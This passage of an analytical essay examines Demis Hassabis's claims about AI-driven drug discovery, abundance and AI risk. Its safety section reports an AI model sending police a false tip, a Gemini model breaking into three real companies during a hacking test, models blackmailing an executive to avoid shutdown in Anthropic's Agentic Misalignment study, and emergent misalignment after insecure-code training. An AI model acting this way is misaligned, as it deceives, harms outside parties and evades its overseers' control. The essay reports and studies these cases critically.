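fractures to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. A drug that prevents 30% of fractures (h = 0.7) needs about 330. If 1% of participants have a relevant fracture each year, a three-year trial must enrol about 11,000 people.

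The formula also supports part of the reply to Teslo. A trial of a drug that prevents half of the fractures needs to record only about 87 fractures, which requires about 2,900 people. Better drugs could therefore make trials smaller or shorter if they have larger effects and are not just more likely to work. But safety testing also limits how small or short a trial can be. Even if none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in a thousand, and a trial must last at least five years to detect a side effect that takes that long to develop.

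Hassabis puts more weight on success rates. In *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic*, he told Dunn that, given "half a dozen more AlphaFold-level breakthroughs", he dreamed of cutting time and cost by perhaps a factor of ten and having more candidates succeed at the next stage. Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would halve the number of candidates tested per approved drug, from ten to five. That could save more money than any speed-up in design, since failures account for much of a new drug's cost, which is $2 billion or more according to Fortune (2026).

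Some evidence suggests that such a gain is possible. Isomorphic Labs pointed out in evidence to the UK Parliament that drugs with support from human genetics are over 2.5 times more likely to succeed in trials. But this is an argument for choosing the right target, and AlphaFold's structures do little to help with that choice. Teslo adds that models will need much more data from people to predict which drugs work, and that this data comes from trials. Australia makes early trials easier to start by letting most of them begin after an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the national regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that sites there start dosing about twice as fast as in the United States.

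Hassabis does not dispute that trials are the harder part. Hvylya reported that in an April 2026 conversation with Harry Stebbings, he acknowledged the regulatory bottleneck and said he expected a full drug-design engine in five to ten years. On that schedule, the engine would arrive between 2031 and 2036, possibly after the decade he gave Pelley had ended, and the drugs it designed would still need trials.

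### From more drugs to the end of disease

Treating most diseases would also require many new drugs. By a common estimate, there are about 7,000 rare diseases, and about 95% have no approved treatment. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. If each one treated a different rare disease that had no treatment, covering them all would take about 133 years, or about 13 if AI increased that rate tenfold. Some drugs treat several diseases, and a few dozen common diseases cause most deaths, so most patients could have a treatment long before there are drugs for most diseases.

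The essay *We've promised to cure all disease for decades* is by a co-founder of the Regeneron Genetics Center, which also set out to find drugs with large-scale data and computation. The centre has read the protein-coding genes of nearly three million people and supplied more than forty drug targets and programmes. The author considers this an unqualified success, though it is still a very long way from curing all disease.

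Investment won't spread evenly across diseases either. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours, because regulators more often accept early signs of benefit and trials finish sooner. Cheap drug design might widen such gaps, since diseases with quick trials would get many more drug candidates, while treatments for ageing, which take decades to test, would fall further behind.

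Even a treatment for every disease would not end disease. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and that took until 184 years after Edward Jenner first tested his vaccine. Microbes also evolve resistance to drugs, and new viruses continue to spread to people from animals. Hassabis's claim that disease could end within a decade is the least supported of the claims he made to Pelley about medicine.

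### Isomorphic Labs as a test

The more modest claims can be checked against the progress of Hassabis's own drug company, Isomorphic Labs. At the time of the broadcast, it aimed to start its first clinical trial by the end of 2025, according to Republic World's *Can AI See, Understand, and Heal Us in Real-Time*. In July 2025 its then president, Colin Murdoch, still called trials "the next big milestone" in an interview with Fortune (2025). No trial began that year, and in January 2026 Hassabis gave a new target of the end of 2026, according to *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026).

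The technology has meanwhile improved a good deal. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs published a technical report on its drug-design engine, IsoDDE. On the test cases least like its training data, the engine correctly placed a small molecule against its protein about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Its lead was smaller on familiar structures. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule binds and can find pockets that are hidden when a protein is on its own. Dubach noted that experimenters had taken 15 years to find one such site. He thought it plausible but unproven that better structural models would help more drugs through phase 2, where most drugs that fail do so because they don't work.

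In September 2026 the company's president, Max Jaderberg, wrote that the engine searches for new molecules in days, so Hassabis's "weeks" has come true for that part of the work. The rest has gone more slowly. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion on 17 November, when it had still not moved any candidate into clinical trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). In its funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology but gave no date for a first human dose. The end-of-2026 target is now less than four weeks away.

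A year's delay is ordinary in this industry and is weak evidence about the quality of the molecules. But Jaderberg was too optimistic when he said in November that "our hypothesis has been proven". Preclinical data cannot prove that a drug works in people, since nearly every drug that fails in trials had encouraging preclinical data too.

Other companies are further along, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that by October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, so even if the FDA approved it, people would still argue about how much credit AI deserved.

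### Radical abundance

"Radical abundance" is Hassabis's term for what happens to the economy if AGI goes well. CBS News described it as "the elimination of scarcity". Hassabis himself talks more about science than scarcity. He told Wired (2025) that AI could bring new cures and new energy sources, and in February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) to expect a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, which would be between 2036 and 2041, after the date he gave Pelley for AGI.

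He argues that AGI would first do research that finds a source of cheap, clean energy, such as nuclear fusion, along with better batteries and materials. This would ease many other shortages, because they are partly shortages of energy. His example in the Wired interview was fresh water, which people can already make from seawater, but only by using a lot of energy.

A modern desalination plant uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre of water. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 25 cents of a total cost of perhaps 70 cents. Free electricity would therefore cut the cost by about a third, leaving about 45 cents for the plant, its membranes and its staff. That is cheap for drinking water, but a tonne of wheat needs 1,000 cubic metres or more, so watering it this way would cost at least $450, about twice what the wheat sells for. For cheap energy to lead to general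 abundance, AI would also have to make building and maintenance cheap, most likely with robots. That is possible, but it makes the argument depend on a second technology.

Critics sometimes overstate the physical limits to abundance. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Using fusion to increase energy use a hundredfold would warm the planet by about 1°C, and a thousandfold increase would warm it by about 10°C, even with no greenhouse gases. Everyone could live far better than the average American does now, but growth on Earth could not continue forever.

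A more serious objection is that abundance may not be widely shared. The world already grows enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry. When Wired's interviewer, Steven Levy, objected that rich countries have abundance and share it badly, Hassabis agreed that people have been poor at cooperating. He hoped abundance itself would help, because people have less to fight over when one person's gain is no longer another's loss. That may be true of water, but it is less convincing for income, because if machines do most of the work, their owners receive most of the earnings unless governments intervene.

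DeepMind gave away the structures from AlphaFold, one of Hassabis's two best-known projects, and anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Investors in the other, Isomorphic, have put in $7.7 billion and will get it back only if its medicines sell for much more than they cost to make. A patent can keep a pill scarce for twenty years even if the pill is as cheap to copy as AlphaFold's data.

Some goods stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in 1976. Examples include a house with the best view in town, a place at the most selective university and the original of Hopper's *Automat*. If food, energy and medicine became nearly free, people would have more money to bid for positional goods, and their prices would rise. Hassabis has not really answered this point. The closest he came on *60 Minutes* was to say that "we need new great philosophers"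 to work out what AI will mean. "Radical abundance" is therefore a reasonable name for a world in which nobody lacks the necessities, but no technology could achieve what CBS called the "elimination of scarcity".

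## Misuse, loss of control and the race between developers

### Who intends the harm

Hassabis raised his two main fears about AI with Pelley, according to CBS News. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use a system to cause harm. He said this was already happening. The second is loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

As an example of misuse, he told TIME the same month that people could take a system built to find cures and use it to find toxins. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) had already shown how easy that is. Urbina and colleagues took a drug-design program that penalised toxic molecules and changed its scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, though someone would still have to make them.

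A small case of loss of control came to light in October 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. Nobody had intended to mislead the police. Testers had told Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and had restricted some actions but not explicitly forbidden it to submit forms. A spam filter caught the tip.

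Misuse can also cause more harm than the attacker intended. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread worldwide and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk. An AI agent sent to steal from a bank could likewise shut down a hospital's network in the process.

Reducing the risk of misuse can increase the risk of losing control, and vice versa. A perfectly obedient system would never escape its user's control, but it would also help a user who wanted to poison someone. A system that refuses such requests must sometimes disobey its user, and its developer has to trust it to disobey only when it should.

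Hassabis's views on misuse and loss of control were stable through 2025. In February he asked in an interview with Axios how to stop bad actors from repurposing a general technology, and said that open-source AI made the problem worse. In April he told TIME that misuse and loss of control were the "two main buckets of risk". In June he told CNN that he worried about them more than about job losses (Eadicicco and Stewart, *Google’s DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about*, 2025). His emphasis shifted slightly. Axios quoted him on autonomous agents only as tools that would be more dangerous "in the wrong hands", while he told TIME that they were also a danger in themselves.

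Hassabis has been less definite about the size of the risk. When TIME asked whether AI systems would tend to deceive people and seek power, he said that the risk was unknown and that the right answer was "somewhere in the middle", because very smart people disagreed. But disagreement among experts justifies a wide range of estimates, not a moderate one. His other conclusion, that researchers should measure the risk before such systems exist, was sounder.

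### The Gemini incident of May 2026

In May 2026 a Google Gemini model reached the open internet while Irregular, an outside firm, was testing its hacking skills, and it got into the systems of three real companies. It guessed passwords to enter one and used login details found in a public repository to enter the other two, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini had treated the three sites as part of the test and stopped each time it identified them as belonging to real companies. It reportedly took no information. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, blamed human error in setting up the test.

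The incident still counts as loss of control despite the human error, because neither Google nor Irregular wanted Gemini to enter those systems. But it was a mild case, since the testers had told the model to break into computers and it mistakenly entered the wrong ones. A model that hid its actions or resisted being stopped would be far more alarming. The incident is also relevant to misuse, because a criminal could deliberately use the same skills against the same companies.

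OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in 2026. At a summit in Dublin that October, Hassabis called the year's AI hacks "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He said current systems were too weak to do major damage but worse could follow within a year or two. The news agency AFP, in CR Hoy's *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026), also described the incidents as cases of loss of control.

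### Teaching values "as you would teach a child"

Hassabis told Pelley that developers have to give AI systems a value system, with guardrails around it, "much in the way that you would teach a child". "They learn by demonstration," he said. "They learn by teaching."

This is a fair outline of the later stage of training, when models learn from answers that people have written or ranked. To use the rankings, engineers fit a scoring program to the choices that judges (people, or another model that follows written principles) make between pairs of answers. In the usual formula, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

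1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. A lead of two points means that judges would choose A about 88% of the time. Finally, the engineers adjust the model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Teaching a model resembles teaching a child in one important way, because nobody can list every situation in advance and both have to apply lessons to cases the teacher never mentioned. But a child starts with a capacity for affection and fear of pain, which parents build on. A model's training rewards whatever the judges approve of, which may be flattery or a confident mistake. Someone with access to a model's weights can also train away its good behaviour in an afternoon, and any remaining fault is present in every copy.

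The aims also differ, since parents raise a child to outgrow their control, whereas Hassabis told TIME he wanted guardrails that even highly capable, self-improving systems could not move.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that training a model to do one harmful thing can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure computer code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the trained model's answers were malicious, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the model had evidently learned something from the apparent motive. A child might do that too, but a parent would not expect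 bad programming homework to make the child malicious in general.

Good training can also fail under pressure. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, these were commercial models that had been trained to behave harmlessly.

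The hacking incidents of 2026 tested outside the laboratory whether models act on the values they are taught, with mixed results. Google says Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real, which is encouraging, but the model had already broken in. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its own models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Teaching models values is worth doing and often works, but developers cannot yet tell in advance where it will fail, so it is a poor substitute for limiting what a system can access.

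### Why each developer may cut safety work

Hassabis told Pelley he worried that competition between developers might turn into "a race to the bottom for safety", according to VentureBeat, whose quotations are not always exact. CBS News only paraphrased this concern. Hassabis had made a similar point to Axios in February, and in 2026 he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history to an audience at Stanford, according to McDowell.

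A simple game shows how this can happen even if every developer values safety. Suppose companies A and B each earn 3 if both do their safety work in full. A company that cuts this work releases its model sooner and takes business worth 2 from its rival. But each company that cuts also adds a risk of an accident, which on average costs each company 1.

| | B does full safety work | B cuts safety work |
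|---|---|---|
| **A does full safety work** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| **A cuts safety work** | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B does its safety work, A earns 4 by cutting its own and 3 by not cutting. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. A is better off cutting in either case, and so is B. Both therefore cut and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if neither had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

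A company gains from cutting corners only if the business it wins is worth more than its own share of the added risk. An executive who believed that cutting corners might well kill everyone, himself included, would have no reason to do it. The argument is strongest for dangers that developers doubt or that fall mainly on other people. It can also apply to an executive who fears such a catastrophe but thinks his rivals are more reckless and wants to reach AGI before they do.

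Real companies also compete repeatedly, so each could hold back as long as the other does. But each would need to see what the other is doing, and outsiders can see little of a company's safety work. Some of this work pays for itself because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so competition need not eliminate it.

An outside authority can change the payoffs by fining any company that cuts safety work. With a fine of 2, A would earn 2 instead of 4 by cutting alone, and −1 instead of 1 if both cut. Full safety work would then be A's better choice whatever B did.

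### The proposal for a standards body

In 2025 Hassabis wanted such an authority to be international but had no specific plan. He told Axios in February that countries were finding it hard to cooperate, and told CNN in June that he hoped this would change as AI grew more sophisticated. In May 2026 he was still talking about closer coordination on regulation over the next five to ten years, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). That timetable was slow, given that he expected AGI in about 2030.

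By July he wanted action within months. On the 14th he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed that the United States set up a standards body for the most capable models. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by a government agency. AI companies would provide most of the money. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said independent experts would hold a majority on the board.

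The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as "frontier", regardless of its country of origin or whether it was open. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its guardrails. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

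In June, a government export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, Axios reported. The episode had just shown how the government might act without a plan like Hassabis's. Hassabis said the administration had responded "very positive[ly]" to his plan and that other laboratory leaders agreed with it at a high level. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) was also favourable.

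Critics of self-regulation argue that a regulator is unlikely to be strict with the companies that fund it. FINRA and its predecessor, for example, inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. Hassabis's independent board would reduce this problem but not remove it.

A more basic weakness is that the compulsory test comes just before release, when a model may already have done harm. Gemini entered the three companies' systems during an evaluation, and a laboratory could lose control of a model that it never meant to sell. Banning an open model from the American market also cannot stop people elsewhere from copying it. Hassabis told Axios that open models might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

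Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios. Under both plans the United States could eventually keep a model off the market, but Amodei would give this power to a government agency, and Hassabis to a private body under government oversight. A private body could pay higher salaries and rewrite its tests faster, while an agency would depend less on the industry's money and goodwill. The two may differ less in practice, since the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

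### "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation"

In October 2026 Kanchwala quoted Hassabis saying "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and reported that he opposed writing rules before people understood the technology better. She thought this was hard to reconcile with his warning in Dublin a week earlier.

The remark is compatible with his July plan. He proposed to start with voluntary tests, make them compulsory only once they worked, and revise them perhaps every quarter. These steps guard against writing a bad rule into law. He had not abandoned the plan by October. Yicai reported that in Dublin he again called for an international standards body and for safeguards like those in biology and nuclear technology. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported that he wanted a balance between regulation and opportunity.

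As a general rule, though, the remark is doubtful. A clumsy law is easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded it. Waiting for a better understanding also fits badly with his forecast of AGI in two to three years. Any company can use the remark against any bill, because someone will always think the bill is wrong.

### Google's own record

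Hassabis warned Pelley about the race while running one of the main competitors. On 25 March 2025, less than four weeks before the broadcast, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and known limits. Google soon opened the model to all users of the Gemini app but did not publish the card until 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called the card "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency.

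At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and to be open about how they did so. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking those promises. Google replied that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety and that it was keeping its commitments.

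Hassabis could compete and still be sincere, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma may want a rule that would put it at a disadvantage if it followed the rule alone. But the race is a poor excuse for publishing test results late. If Google had already done the tests, releasing the results on time would have done little to hurt its position. Calling the model "experimental" is also a weak defence, because Google was offering it to the general public.

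When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. In February 2025 Google dropped its wider promise not to use AI for weapons and surveillance. Hassabis told TIME that he had not compromised, because the world had become more dangerous and capable open models were available to everyone. He said "nothing's changed about our principles", which had always been to weigh benefits against harms. But promising never to do something rules out weighing its benefits. His point about open models is also how developers in a race reason when they give up a restraint because their competitors don't share it.

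Hassabis told *The Guardian* in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer. In a July 2026 proposal, he wrote that "we are locked" in the race and urged the leading companies to publish technical details of their models. About two weeks later, Irregular told Google about the three break-ins. Google decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind when Irregular told Google, though there is no evidence that he made the decision. His proposal does not explicitly require companies to report such incidents.
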